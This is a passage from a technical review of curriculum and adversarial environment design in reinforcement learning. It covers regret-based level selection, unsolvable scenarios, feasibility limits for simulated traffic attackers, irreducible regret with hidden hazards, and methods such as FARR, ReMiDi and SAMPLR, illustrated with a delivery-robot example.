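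Cho and colleagues also removed each part of the score in turn, using five training runs:

| Score | Mazes solved | Walker, mean return |
|---|---|---|
| TRACED | 70% | 90 |
| Without co-learnability | 50% | 78 |
| Without the motion-prediction error | 60% | 62 |

In mazes, the improved regret estimate alone did worse than co-learnability alone and slightly worse than ACCEL, whose success rate works out to about 57%. On the walker, the order was reversed. The evidence for either part alone is weak because the standard errors are large, up to 10 percentage points in the mazes and 18 points of return on the walker. The evidence for the combination looks stronger, and it had a similar lead, 72% to 54%, in a shorter comparison with twice as many parallel maze simulations.

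Cho and colleagues report TRACED's results after 10,000 updates rather than 20,000 because success rates fluctuated in longer runs with both TRACED and ACCEL. An engineer using either method would need a good rule for when to stop training.

### Scoring a level by how much it changes the policy

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, drop the attempt to estimate regret. Their method performs a trial update on a level, measures how much the policy network's weights change, and then discards the update. The score is

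S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α

where θ stands for the network's weights (not the level's settings, as elsewhere) and α is the learning rate. The reasoning starts from a straight-line approximation, in which the improvement on a level equals the slope of the return times the change in the weights. If the update follows that slope exactly, the change is α times the slope, so the improvement equals the squared change divided by α. A level that changes the policy a lot should then be one on which the student is improving quickly.

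Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation is idealized. Real updates use a small random sample of episodes, and squaring prevents changes in opposite directions from canceling out. On the windy walkway, lucky and unlucky crossings would push the weights in different directions with no lasting benefit, yet each push would receive a positive score. A level on which the student always fails in the way it expects would change the weights very little, so PACE would probably neglect the blind corner as well.

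Over ten training runs, PACE's students solved an average of 83% of the 12 test mazes, compared with 70% for PLR, 65% each for robust PLR and ACCEL, and 60% for training on random levels. In mazes 51 tiles wide, PACE's success rate was 72%. On 20 Craftax worlds, PACE's average return was 31.2, compared with 27.7 for random levels and 25.4 for PLR, the best of the older replay methods.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because Yuan and colleagues chose the buffer size, replay probability and temperature using the same 12 mazes and 20 worlds on which they report results. They also didn't compare PACE with SFL, which would have been the more informative test, since both methods look for levels on which the student can make progress now.

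### Checks against exact regret

A score can improve training without being a good estimate of regret. Learnability, for example, improves training even though it assigns a score of zero to the solvable level with the highest regret. Higher success rates on test mazes therefore can't show that MNA or TRACED estimates regret more accurately than PVL.

Mead and colleagues do not compare MNA with exact regret on individual levels, nor do Yuan and colleagues compare PACE with it. Cho and colleagues derive a bound that links their motion-prediction error to part of the regret, but their main experiments judge the score by how well the trained students perform. A direct check would be fairly easy in mazes, where Monette and colleagues have already used true regret. A comparison of exact and estimated regret exists for a small task with keys and chests and is discussed below.

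Rutherford and colleagues came closest to measuring exact regret with a teacher they call Perfect Regret. It works like SFL but scores levels by the failure rate, 1 − p, and samples only levels that a program has confirmed to be solvable. In JaxNav, this score is nearly exact regret, apart from differences in speed and near misses. Perfect Regret was the only method to match SFL on both the worst-case test and the hand-designed levels, which supports the theory behind regret and indicates that the problem lies in the estimates.

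The tie between Perfect Regret and SFL is surprising because Perfect Regret gives its highest scores to solvable levels that the student always fails, while SFL ignores them. Perhaps practice on slightly easier levels was enough for the student to learn to solve the hard ones. Such practice may not be enough for a hazard that requires a completely different response, such as turning back. Without the check for solvability, the Perfect Regret score did poorly because the teacher filled the student's training with impossible levels.

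## Whether unsolvable scenarios are avoided

True regret should not need a separate check for solvability, unlike the failure rate that Perfect Regret used as its score. Dennis and colleagues argue that the student and the antagonist do equally badly on an unsolvable level, so the teacher gets no reward for building one.

The student's regret on an unsolvable level is zero if every policy earns the same return there. The maze task meets this condition because every failure earns 0, whether the agent wanders in circles or stands still. In a maze with no path to the goal, the best achievable return is therefore 0, and so is the student's regret.

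The blocked door in the delivery table does not meet the condition, because a robot that keeps trying to get through has a regret of 5. A regret-maximizing teacher may therefore keep offering this level until the robot learns to give up. This is useful for training a cautious robot, which needs to learn to give up at blocked doors.

### How much regret an unsolvable level can have

The theorem about succeeding wherever success is possible also limits the regret on unsolvable levels. Both the student and the best policy fail there, so the regret is at most the spread of failure returns, F_max − F_min. On a solvable level that the student always fails, the regret is at least S_min − F_max, which the theorem requires to be larger than that spread. So under the theorem's conditions, a teacher that measures regret exactly picks a solvable level that the student always fails before any unsolvable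 one.

Once the student succeeds on every solvable level, its regret can be higher on an unsolvable level, because its regret on solvable levels is then at most S_max − S_min. With 20 extra points per delivery, the delivery robot's rewards satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the slow policy still has its largest regret at the blocked door, so the teacher's best choice against it is to block the door. Blocked doors also make up more than half of the teacher's levels in the equilibrium for the original table. So even in theory, maximizing regret only excludes unsolvable levels where the student's behavior makes no difference.

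What the student learns from unsolvable scenarios depends on the reward. In Lava World, an agent that searches the platform for a goal hidden in the lava loses 20 points over the episode, while one that jumps in at once loses about 15. Searching therefore gives the agent a regret of up to 5, which it can reduce only by jumping in sooner. This is probably why Lanier and colleagues' regret-maximizing teacher still put a minority of its goals in the lava. An engineer who penalizes a delivery robot for every second it waits at a blocked door could likewise teach it to crash early, if a crash ends the episode.

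### Impossible tasks, unavoidable harm and unsolved levels

A robot can fail on every attempt at a level for three different reasons:

- **The task is impossible but the harm is avoidable.** The door is blocked, and the robot can stop before hitting it.
- **The harm is unavoidable.** A heavy trolley rolls out of a side room just in front of the robot and hits it whatever it does.
- **The level is solvable but the student has never solved it.** A wet patch lies past a blind corner. A careful robot could cross it, but this one has skidded every time.

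The table gives illustrative returns for a student that behaves the same way on every attempt and predicts its own returns accurately.

| Level | Best possible return | Student's return | True regret | MaxMC | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked door | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rolling trolley | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet patch past a blind corner | 5 | −20 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Both computable scores correctly exclude the trolley, but they also exclude the two levels the robot could learn from. The estimation errors described above are therefore part of why regret-based methods seem to avoid unsolvable levels.

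If the robot stops at the blocked door even once, its best return there rises to 0 and MaxMC becomes positive. Learnability stays at zero because the robot still never delivers the parcel, so a teacher that selects by learnability will never pick a blocked door. A teacher that uses MNA won't either, because MNA sets the score of every unsolved level to zero. With SFL's default settings, the robot would meet blocked doors only among the random levels that make up half of its training.

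The engineer could count a prompt stop at a blocked door as a success. This is simple when the door's state is a simulator parameter, but much harder for terrain, where perhaps nobody knows whether a particular combination of steps and trenches is passable.

The trolley level can have some regret too. If braking reduced the penalty from 20 to 12, a student that didn't brake would have a regret of 8 and should learn from it. Discounting can also create regret that benefits nobody to reduce. With γ = 0.99, a collision penalty of 20 is discounted to 18.1 at step 10 and 12.1 at step 50, so a robot can reduce its regret by about 6 points just by postponing the collision from step 10 to step 50.

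### How many unsolvable levels the teachers choose

A path-finding program can check whether a maze is solvable. Dennis and colleagues measured the shortest path from start to goal and counted it as zero if no path existed. The average for PAIRED's mazes kept rising during training, which couldn't have happened if most of them had become impossible. The average doesn't give the share of impossible mazes, though, because a few long paths can offset many zeros.

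The JaxNav measurements of Rutherford and colleagues give a rough upper limit on the share of unsolvable levels. An unsolvable level has a success rate of zero, so the share can be no higher than the average failure rate. That limit is about 16% for the PLR buffers and 6% for the ACCEL buffers, compared with 31% for random levels. For SFL, learnability gives a tighter limit. An unsolvable level has zero learnability, and SFL's levels averaged 0.22 out of a possible 0.25, so at most about 12% could have been unsolvable.

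These limits are reassuring, but PLR and ACCEL kept the share of unsolvable levels low mainly by filling their buffers with levels the student had already mastered. The limits also come from a single navigation task. The share could be very different for robots that rarely solve their terrain, which the section on walking robots discusses.

### Excluding levels below a threshold

Lanier and colleagues exclude unsolvable levels explicitly by penalizing the adversary for them. In their method, Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), the adversary tries to minimize this payoff:

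- U(π, θ) if level θ is *feasible*, meaning that some policy can earn an expected return of at least λ on it, and
- C if it is not.

Because C is larger than any return the student can earn, the adversary always does worse by choosing an infeasible level than by choosing any feasible one, so no equilibrium includes infeasible levels. Lanier and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the ordinary maximin game played on the feasible levels alone. The engineer sets λ but doesn't have to list the feasible levels in advance.

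The paper's cabinet game shows the effect. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle one is harder and the right one is locked. The values λ = 1 and C = 500 are from the paper, but the other payoffs below are illustrative.

| Game | Robot's choice | Left | Middle | Locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reach | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| Original | Don't reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FARR | Reach | 10 | 5 | 500 |
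| FARR | Don't reach | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The best return with the locked cabinet is 0, which is below λ, so FARR replaces both payoffs in that column with 500. The adversary then moves the bowl from the locked cabinet to the middle one, and the robot switches from never reaching to always reaching.

Reaching has a regret of 5 when the cabinet is locked and none otherwise. Not reaching has a regret of 10 for the left cabinet, 5 for the middle one and 0 for the locked one. With these payoffs and a regret-maximizing teacher, the robot reaches two-thirds of the time at equilibrium. The teacher uses the locked cabinet, which is infeasible, two-thirds of the time and the left cabinet one-third of the time. It never uses the middle cabinet, which is the hardest feasible level.

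The middle cabinet drops out because reaching gains only 5 points there, compared with 10 at the left cabinet. This is a small example of the objection Lanier and colleagues raise about the hardest solvable levels. They accept that regret is useful for training a broadly capable agent when the engineer has no preference among tasks.

Always reaching is the right policy only if the robot will never face a locked cabinet after deployment, as the example assumes. If some cabinets are locked, a robot trained with FARR will have had no practice recognizing them.

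The result also depends on λ. In the cabinet game, any value above 0 and up to 5 works. At λ = 0, the locked cabinet counts as feasible and the robot again stops reaching. Above 5, the middle cabinet counts as infeasible and the robot trains only on the easy one. Lanier and colleagues recommend deriving λ from the application, ideally by setting it to the lowest return an optimal agent would earn in any situation expected in use.

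Under that advice, the delivery robot's engineer must either set λ above 0, which removes the blocked doors from training, or set λ = 0, which keeps them but makes maximin select stop for every corridor. A policy that could recognize a blocked door in time would avoid this tradeoff, but none of the three policies in the delivery table can.

### FARR against regret in experiments

FARR outperformed regret in Lava World with λ = −10, which makes a goal feasible if and only if it is on solid ground. Training on uniformly random goals was no better than training on adversarial ones. Most possible goal positions were in the lava, so the agent trained on random goals also learned to jump in.

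The other experiments used a running robot, a hopper and a two-legged walker in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The adversary chose the two parameters that shaped the distribution of random forces on the robot's torso, and some choices made progress virtually impossible. For each robot and each of its three thresholds, Lanier and colleagues measured the lowest average return over all feasible distributions.

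The failure-maximizing adversary consistently chose the hardest distributions, which were infeasible at every λ tested, and its students failed to learn. FARR's adversary mixed moderate distributions with some at the edge of what was feasible, and its students did well in all nine settings. The paper names only two settings where the regret-based teacher was also suitable: the running robot with λ = 1000 and the hopper with λ = 600.

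The test favors FARR because it measures the worst return among scenarios where a return of λ is achievable, which is what FARR optimizes. The regret-based teacher isn't given λ. A test that measured the largest shortfall from the best achievable return would probably favor regret-based training. The experiments support using FARR when an engineer can say what return the robot should always be able to reach, but they don't show that regret-based training fails to minimize regret.

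Checking feasibility takes a lot of computation. For each candidate level, Lanier and colleagues train a separate policy on that level alone and use its return to estimate the best achievable return. Each round adds three random levels and one new student policy, so about three-quarters of the policies are trained only to evaluate levels. The regret objective in their comparison uses the same estimates. One MuJoCo experiment took about 72 hours.

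Verifying the results took even more training. For each body, they divided the adversary's choices into a grid of 121 settings and trained seven policies on each, or 847 in total. The running robot alone took about 5.9 billion steps, at 7 million per policy. Doing this for each terrain would be infeasible for a quadruped that needs a billion steps per policy.

Training the student, the adversary and the evaluating policy together takes less compute, but it failed in Lava World. Their strategies kept cycling, and the worst return over the reachable goals never rose above −9 for either FARR or the regret objective.

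FARR's estimates can also wrongly exclude solvable levels. If the evaluating policy never learns to cross the wet patch past the blind corner, FARR classifies that level as infeasible and the adversary avoids it. A longer search for a solution reduces this risk but takes more computation. Lanier and colleagues also acknowledge that their adversary finds new levels by random search, which would be a serious weakness when levels have many parameters.

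### Unavoidable collisions in simulated traffic

Researchers who generate dangerous traffic for self-driving cars usually ask the narrower question of whether the car could have avoided the collision. The three systems below don't use regret. Each controls another vehicle that threatens the car and limits that vehicle's behavior to keep collisions avoidable. None has a directly reported count of unavoidable collisions, but figures for two of them set an upper limit.

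Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, estimate the car's *largest feasible region*, the set of states from which some way of driving avoids every future collision. They define a value for each state s:

V(s) = min over policies π of the highest h(sₜ) at any later time t

Here h is −1 if the nearest vehicle is more than 10 cm away and 18 if it is closer. Some policy can always maintain that distance if and only if V is zero or less.

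A network learns to predict V from 300,000 recorded interactions involving two driving programs, because live tests of one car would show only which collisions its own program can avoid. While the car is inside the region where a collision is still avoidable, the attacking vehicle earns reward for reaching a point on the car's route. Once the car leaves that region or is about to, training instead favors actions that make the collision avoidable again.

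This limit applies at every moment, whereas FARR evaluates each level as a whole. It also uses one network instead of a separate policy for each level. The limit is more useful than FARR for choosing among the delivery robot's levels, since it excludes only the rolling trolley. It allows the blocked door because the robot can avoid harm by stopping. It should also allow the blind corner, if the recorded data include enough careful driving for the network to learn that the corner is passable.

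At intersections in two simulated towns, the car collided with FREA's attackers in 5.0% and 5.7% of runs, compared with 37.5% and 30.0% without the limit. These figures include unavoidable collisions, so at most about 5% or 6% of runs with FREA can have contained one. Chen and colleagues also report an "infeasible ratio" of 31% and 27%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of moments on the way to a collision that fall outside the feasible region, and every path that ends in a collision includes some of these moments.

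They also trained a new driving policy in each kind of traffic, which tests directly whether unavoidable collisions are bad for training. The table shows the share of test runs with a collision.

| Training traffic | Town05, ordinary traffic | Town05, FREA attackers | Town02, ordinary traffic | Town02, FREA attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11% | 39% | 39% | 79% |
| Attackers without a limit | 17% | 36% | 40% | 79% |
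| FREA attackers | 3% | 31% | 40% | 73% |

In Town05, training against unlimited attackers made the car worse in ordinary traffic, while training against FREA's attackers made it better, as expected if unavoidable collisions hinder learning. But in Town02, the benefit in ordinary traffic disappeared, and even the best car collided in 73% of runs against attackers.

The improved car in Town05 also completed more of the route and took longer to finish, 75 seconds compared with 68 for the car trained in ordinary traffic. It may have learned to drive more cautiously. In Town02, the two cars took about the same time.

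*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines the same feasible region with a model of human driving. At each step, the model proposes the 20 most likely motions for the attacking vehicle. SaFeR picks the motion that brings the attacking vehicle closest to the car while a collision remains avoidable. If every motion leads outside the region, it picks the one with the lowest predicted V.

The resulting scenarios went through two tests. In the first, the car followed its recorded path without reacting, and it collided in 76% of the scenarios built from each of two collections of real traffic, Waymo and nuPlan. In the second, a planner that could react drove the car and got through 86.5% of the Waymo scenarios and 80.1% of the nuPlan ones, so at most 13.5% of the Waymo scenarios and 19.9% of the nuPlan ones were unsolvable. Without the feasibility limit, the planner got through only 52.7%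 of the Waymo scenarios.

The true shares of unsolvable scenarios could be much lower, because a collision with one planner doesn't prove that every planner would have collided. Cui and colleagues overlook this when they call most collisions from a rival generator theoretically unavoidable on the grounds that the planner solved only about a third of its scenarios. They used SaFeR's scenarios only to test planners, not to train a driving policy.

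Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ScenePilot* that FREA's region depends on the driving programs used to learn it, so a state may count as hopeless even though a better driver could escape. This is partly fair. The region is defined over all possible policies, but the network learns it from the behavior of only a few, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the region's boundary shifts with the training settings.

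ScenePilot instead calculates feasibility from the physics of braking and steering. For two vehicles driving towards each other at speeds v₁ and v₂, with maximum decelerations a₁ and a₂, the distance needed to stop is

v₁²/(2a₁) + v₂²/(2a₂)

The paper sets these decelerations to 3 m/s² for the car and 4 m/s² for the attacker. At 6 metres per second each, the two vehicles need 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 metres to stop. The feasibility score compares such distances with the actual gaps, lengthwise and sideways, and increases with how far the vehicles could move apart before impact. A negative score counts as an unavoidable collision. The formula includes only two vehicles, so it doesn't account for whether swerving would take the car into a third vehicle or off the road.

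Three driving policies collided in 89% of ScenePilot's scenarios on average, compared with 83% for ChatScene, the strongest earlier generator. ScenePilot also had a smaller share of moments with a negative score, not counting the last 0.8 seconds before impact. Because that share counts moments rather than collisions, it doesn't set an upper limit on the share of collisions that were unavoidable.

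Ruan and colleagues continued training one of the driving policies on ScenePilot's scenarios, using eight routes of each scenario type for training and two others for testing. The policy's collision rate fell from 85% to 7%, compared with 13% after training on ChatScene's scenarios. Most of ScenePilot's advantage came from lane changes and unprotected left turns, and it did worse than ChatScene on two kinds of obstacle. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feasibility limit, because the two generators differ in many other ways.

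Although the scenarios were designed to be solvable, too much of this training could teach the policy to avoid collisions by stopping. Ruan and colleagues therefore considered only saved versions of the policy that completed more than 30% of the route, since the dangerous encounters typically come after that point. A car that drove a third of the way and then stopped for good would still pass this check. Such stopping is unlikely to explain the whole result, because an overall score that includes route completion rose from 0.53 to 0.90.

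## Hazards the robot cannot see

Even a solvable level can leave the student with regret that training cannot remove. Regret measures how far the student falls short of the best policy for the actual level. On a wet floor, that policy drives slowly from the start, but the student has to choose its speed before it finds out whether the floor is wet.

Take the dry floor and the wet patch from the delivery table, leave out the blocked door, and suppose the two floors look identical. Driving fast earns 10 on the dry floor and −20 on the wet one, while driving slowly earns 7 and 5. Fast therefore has a regret of 0 or 25, and slow has a regret of 3 or 0. If the student drives fast with probability p, its expected regret is 3(1 − p) on the dry floor and 25p on the wet one. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

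3(1 − p) = 25p, which gives p = 3/28 ≈ 0.107

The minimax regret policy drives fast about 11% of the time, and its regret is 75/28 ≈ 2.68 on both wet and dry floors. The teacher settles on making 3/28 of the floors wet. If fewer were wet, the student could average less than 2.68 in regret by always driving fast, and if more were wet, it could do so by always driving slowly.

### Regret that no policy can remove

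The 2.68 points are *irreducible regret*, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines as the smallest average regret that any available policy can achieve on a given mix of levels.

Not every hidden quantity causes irreducible regret. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, prove that it is zero whenever a single action is best in all the states that fit what the agent has observed. If the robot can't tell spilled water from spilled juice, but should slow down for both, its ignorance costs nothing. For a choice between two actions, they give an exact formula:

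irreducible regret = ½ × (E|δ| − |E[δ]|)

Here E is the average over the possible states, and δ is how much more the first action earns than the second. Going fast earns 3 more than going slow on a dry floor and 25 less on a wet one. If 1% of floors are wet, E|δ| is 3.22 and |E[δ]| is 2.72, so the irreducible regret is half the difference, or 0.25. If 3/28 of floors are wet, the average of δ is zero and the irreducible regret peaks at 2.68. The regret-maximizing teacher therefore picks the mix of wet and dry floors where not seeing the water reduces the robot's expected reward most.

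### Caution that ignores the odds

If 1% of real floors are wet, driving fast has an expected return of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, while driving slowly has 6.98. The minimax regret policy earns 7.27, which is 2.43 less than driving fast. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* shows that an exact minimax regret policy can fall short of the best expected return in use by at most the irreducible regret on the teacher's worst mix minus the irreducible regret on the real mix. Here that limit is 2.68 − 0.25 = 2.43, which equals the robot's loss.

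How often the robot drives fast depends only on the rewards. If a skid brought the return down to −40 instead of −20, the robot would drive fast 6.25% of the time instead of 10.7%. If wet floors became ten times rarer, its driving wouldn't change.

One argument for minimax regret is that the engineer may not have a reliable estimate of how often floors are wet. Jiang objects in his thesis that randomizing over a large space of simulated environments requires "arbitrary distributional assumptions". The frequency of wet floors also varies with the building, the season and the cleaning schedule. The minimax regret policy has an average regret of 2.68 however many floors are wet. Always driving fast has an average regret of 0.25 if 1% of floors are wet, but 7.5 if 30% are.

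The argument against regret-based training is that engineers often know something about how frequently hazards occur. They could instead maximize the expected return under stated probabilities, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the use of prior knowledge as the advantage of that approach. A building manager who has logged one wet floor per hundred deliveries could reasonably object to a robot that crawls down nine corridors in ten. If the points reflect what she cares about, the robot is too cautious. But if 20 points is too small a penalty for skidding into somebody, the reward is wrong, and training on realistic frequencies would not correct it.

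Choosing the speed at random is also an odd form of caution, since the robot still skids on 11% of wet floors. Always driving slowly avoids these skids, and its largest regret is 3, slightly more than the random policy's 2.68. An engineer who worries about skids should probably prefer always driving slowly, even though minimax regret ranks it lower.

Sometimes the robot can test for a hazard it cannot see. Suppose a short braking test reveals whether the floor is wet but lowers the return by 1 point. The robot then earns 9 on dry floors and 4 on wet ones, for a regret of 1 on both, and the minimax regret policy is to run the test. If 1% of floors are wet, testing earns 8.95 on average, which is less than driving fast earns, so a robot trained for expected return would skip the test. Quadrupeds that walk without terrain sensing (covered in a later section) also have to learn about the ground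 by stepping on it.

### Learning stalls on levels that cannot improve

Irreducible regret also affects what the student learns on other levels. Suppose the level space includes a corridor with a sharp bend that the student can see. The student clips the wall there and has a regret of 2.5, which practice could reduce to zero. But the hidden floors have a regret of 2.68, so a teacher that maximizes regret keeps offering them and never offers the bend.

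Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this *regret stagnation* in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. The minimax regret rule also doesn't rank a robot that avoids the wall above one that clips it, because both have the same largest regret.

The main example uses T-mazes, in which the agent turns left or right at a junction and earns 1 at the goal or −1 at the wrong end. The agent can't see the goal, so it has to guess and earns 0 on average, while the best policy for either maze earns 1. Its regret is therefore 1, compared with at most 0.9 in ordinary mazes. At equilibrium, the teacher offers each of the two T-mazes half the time and never offers ordinary mazes.

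The theorem about succeeding wherever success is possible also doesn't cover the T-mazes, because each maze can be solved on its own but no single policy reliably solves both. On the delivery floors, moving slowly works on both, so the hidden water delays the robot but need not prevent it from making deliveries.

### Refining minimax regret in rounds

The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose is *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*. It applies the regret rule in rounds:

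1. The student and a teacher train to an equilibrium over all levels.
2. The student's behavior becomes fixed for every history that can occur on the levels this teacher uses. A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far.
3. A new teacher trains the student on the remaining levels, and the student may change its behavior only after other histories.
4. The rounds continue until some teacher has used every level.

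Beukman and colleagues prove that the largest regret over all levels stays at its minimum in every round. Regret on levels from earlier rounds doesn't change, and the largest regret on the remaining levels never rises.

For the delivery robot, the first round locks in the 11% rule on the identical floors. The second teacher then presents the bend, and the student learns to brake for it because the bend is visible. But the robot drives no faster on ordinary dry floors. Those were among the first teacher's levels, so their regret stays at 2.68. The refinement stops hidden hazards from crowding out other lessons, but it doesn't change how the robot responds to those hazards.

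Beukman and colleagues show why applying minimax regret afresh after each observation fails. In their example, an agent must bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, after seeing a clue that is right 99% of the time. Following the clue wins $98 on average, against $100 for a policy that always bets on the correct level, so the regret is $2. If the agent applied the rule again after seeing the clue, it would bet at random, with a regret of $100, because both levels would still be possible and the rule ignores their probabilities. A delivery robot that recalculated in this way would disregard the evidence about the floor that it had gained from a slight slip.

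### ReMiDi in experiments

ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, approximates these rounds with several replay buffers. It runs robust PLR on the first buffer for a fixed number of rounds, then opens another. Before adding a new level, it repeats the student's actions on the levels in the earlier buffers and compares the observations. If the observations match those from an earlier level for the whole episode, ReMiDi rejects the new level. If they diverge at some point, ReMiDi can add the level, but the student learns only from the part of the episode after that point. One network plays all the levels, so ReMiDi preserves earlier behavior only approximately.

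In the first test, an agent chose between two actions on six levels. When each level had its own observation, ordinary minimax regret training reached zero regret on all six. When the levels came in pairs that shared an observation, the teacher soon offered only the pair with the highest regret, so the agent never learned the best response to the other pairs. ReMiDi reached the lowest possible regret on every pair.

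The maze test let the teacher choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary test mazes, where ReMiDi did better. In another version, the teacher could blank out everything the agent saw, and Robust PLR trained almost entirely on these blind levels. Its agent still solved many of the test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's, so stagnation doesn't always ruin a policy.

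A game with 64 levers gives the clearest result. On some levels the agent could see which lever was correct. On the others it had to guess, and the reward was ten times as large. The agents trained with ReMiDi and robust PLR both satisfied minimax regret, and both guessed correctly about one time in 64, which is roughly chance. When the correct lever was visible, ReMiDi's agent always pulled it, but robust PLR's agent failed because it had almost never trained on such levels.

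The last test used four simulated bodies. On some levels, the robot had to walk while a disturbance rescaled its motor commands. On others, it had to guess the sign of a hidden number, gaining 10,000 points if it was right and losing 10,000 if it was wrong. The table shows the mean walking return without disturbances over ten training runs.

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
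| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Failure-maximizing teacher | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

The teachers used exact regret in the first three tests and a close substitute in the last, so poor estimates don't explain the failures. But Beukman and colleagues built these tasks to produce irreducible regret, and a guess worth 10,000 points outweighs any reward for walking. They acknowledge that stagnation was not a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that the usual scores are too inaccurate for the teacher to keep choosing the levels with the most irreducible regret. More accurate scores could therefore make stagnation worse, but inaccurate ones don't reliably prevent it, because chance outcomes can inflate them too.

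ReMiDi also requires checking whether two levels can produce the same history. This was easy to compute in these deterministic tests. A real robot's sensors are noisy, so no two runs down a corridor would match exactly, and a strict comparison would treat every level as new. Beukman and colleagues suggest learning a model of how likely a history is on the earlier levels and setting a threshold on that likelihood. An engineer would have to decide how similar two floors must look to count as indistinguishable to the robot.

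### Training frequencies become assumptions

Even if every level gets enough practice, the teacher changes how often hidden hazards occur in training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this *curriculum-induced covariate shift* in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) examines how such a shift affects training stability, but the problem would remain even if training were perfectly stable.

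Suppose the robot feels a slight slip, which happens on 50% of wet floors and 5% of dry ones. If 1% of floors are wet, the chance of water after a slip is about 9% by Bayes' rule. If 3/28 of floors are wet, as in the teacher's levels, it is about 55%. If the returns for the rest of the corridor are the same as before, slowing down gives a higher expected return only when the chance of water is above 3/28, or 10.7%. A robot trained on real frequencies should therefore keep its speed after the slip, and one trained on the teacher's levels should slow down. Without calculating these percentages, the network learns whichever response gave higher returns in training, and that depends on the mix of floors.

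The shift does no harm when the history reveals the hidden setting. If the robot can see that the floor is wet, the right response is the same however often wet floors come up. The shift causes problems with *aleatoric parameters*, Jiang and colleagues' term for parameters that remain uncertain given everything the agent has observed.

The problem was first demonstrated in a game where an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points, while a correct banana earns 10. Always eating the banana is best, with an expected return of 3.0 compared with 2.1 for the apple. Robust PLR kept switching which fruit was usually correct, and its agents did worst. Agents trained on random levels had a return of only about 1, because they struggled to get through the rooms.

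The simplest correction is to let the teacher choose the number of rooms but draw the correct fruit at its real frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*, and it worked well here because the fruit affects only the final reward. Naive grounding would work less well for the delivery robot, which would encounter water in 1% of training episodes and get little practice at recovering from a skid.

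### Practice on rare hazards with realistic odds

Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR) lets the teacher choose the hidden settings but corrects what the student learns from them. It extends robust PLR and changes each training step as follows:

1. The student is partway through a level that the teacher picked, perhaps one with far more water than usual.
2. A belief model works out how likely each hidden setting is, given the real frequencies and the history so far.
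3. The program draws one setting from those probabilities and puts a second simulator in the same physical state with that setting.
4. The student acts in the second simulator and learns from the resulting reward and next state, which Jiang and colleagues call a *fictitious transition*.

The teacher can therefore place a wet patch that sends the robot into a sideways skid, but the robot learns to drive on from there with realistic odds of more water ahead. At equilibrium, the policy is close to the best possible for the real frequencies, even in situations that arise mainly on rare levels. Training on real frequencies alone doesn't guarantee this.

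SAMPLR removes the caution that came from minimax regret. If 1% of floors are wet and the robot can't tell which, it learns to drive fast and accept a skid on each wet floor. The extra wet floors in training give it practice at dealing with the skid.

### Racing on black ice

Jiang and colleagues tested SAMPLR in the car-racing game, with ice that didn't show in the car's images. The car could neither accelerate nor brake on an icy tile. Each tile was icy with probability q, which they drew separately for each track from a Beta(1, 15) distribution. The mean of that distribution is about 6%, so most tracks had little ice. After the car crosses N₊ icy tiles and N₋ clear ones, the updated distribution for q is Beta(1 + N₊, 15 + N₋). For example, after 4 icy tiles and 16 clear ones, the expected share of icy tiles ahead is 5/36, or about 14%.

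Each method trained for 5 million steps on simple tracks, with ten runs. The table shows mean returns on Formula 1 tracks.

| Ice on test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic (about 6%) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

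SAMPLR and naive grounding did equally well at the realistic ice rate. SAMPLR did better on icier tracks, and the difference was statistically significant at 40%, 60% and 80% ice. The comparison with naive grounding is the most informative because both methods correct for the real frequencies, but only SAMPLR lets the teacher add ice. Still, a return of −1 at 60% shows that the car barely got round those tracks.

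Robust PLR showed the car less ice in training than random tracks did. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is probably because a car can get more reward on clear tracks, which also leaves room for more regret. In the paper's introduction, they warn of the opposite problem, where a car sees too much ice in training and then drives slowly in fair weather. The experiment shows that a regret-based teacher can distort the frequency of a hidden hazard, but it gives no example of an overcautious driver.

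The SAMPLR paper concludes from the method's return at the realistic rate that the car did not become overly cautious. That is reasonable, since slow driving lowers the return. But as in the earlier racing tests, returns alone don't show whether the car slowed down or steered better.

### What the correction needs to know

SAMPLR needs the real frequency of every hidden setting the teacher controls. For the delivery robot, that means how often floors are wet and, if wet patches tend to occur together, how much one patch raises the odds of another. Jiang and colleagues suggest taking the frequencies from field data or the task's specification, or estimating them from samples during training.

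A biased estimate of how often floors are wet produces a biased policy. Suppose the engineer finds that 1% of floors are wet in summer, but 15% are wet in winter. A robot trained on the summer estimate will still drive fast in winter, for an expected return of 5.5, when driving slowly would give 6.7. The minimax regret policy would give about 6.6 without needing an estimate of how often floors are wet.

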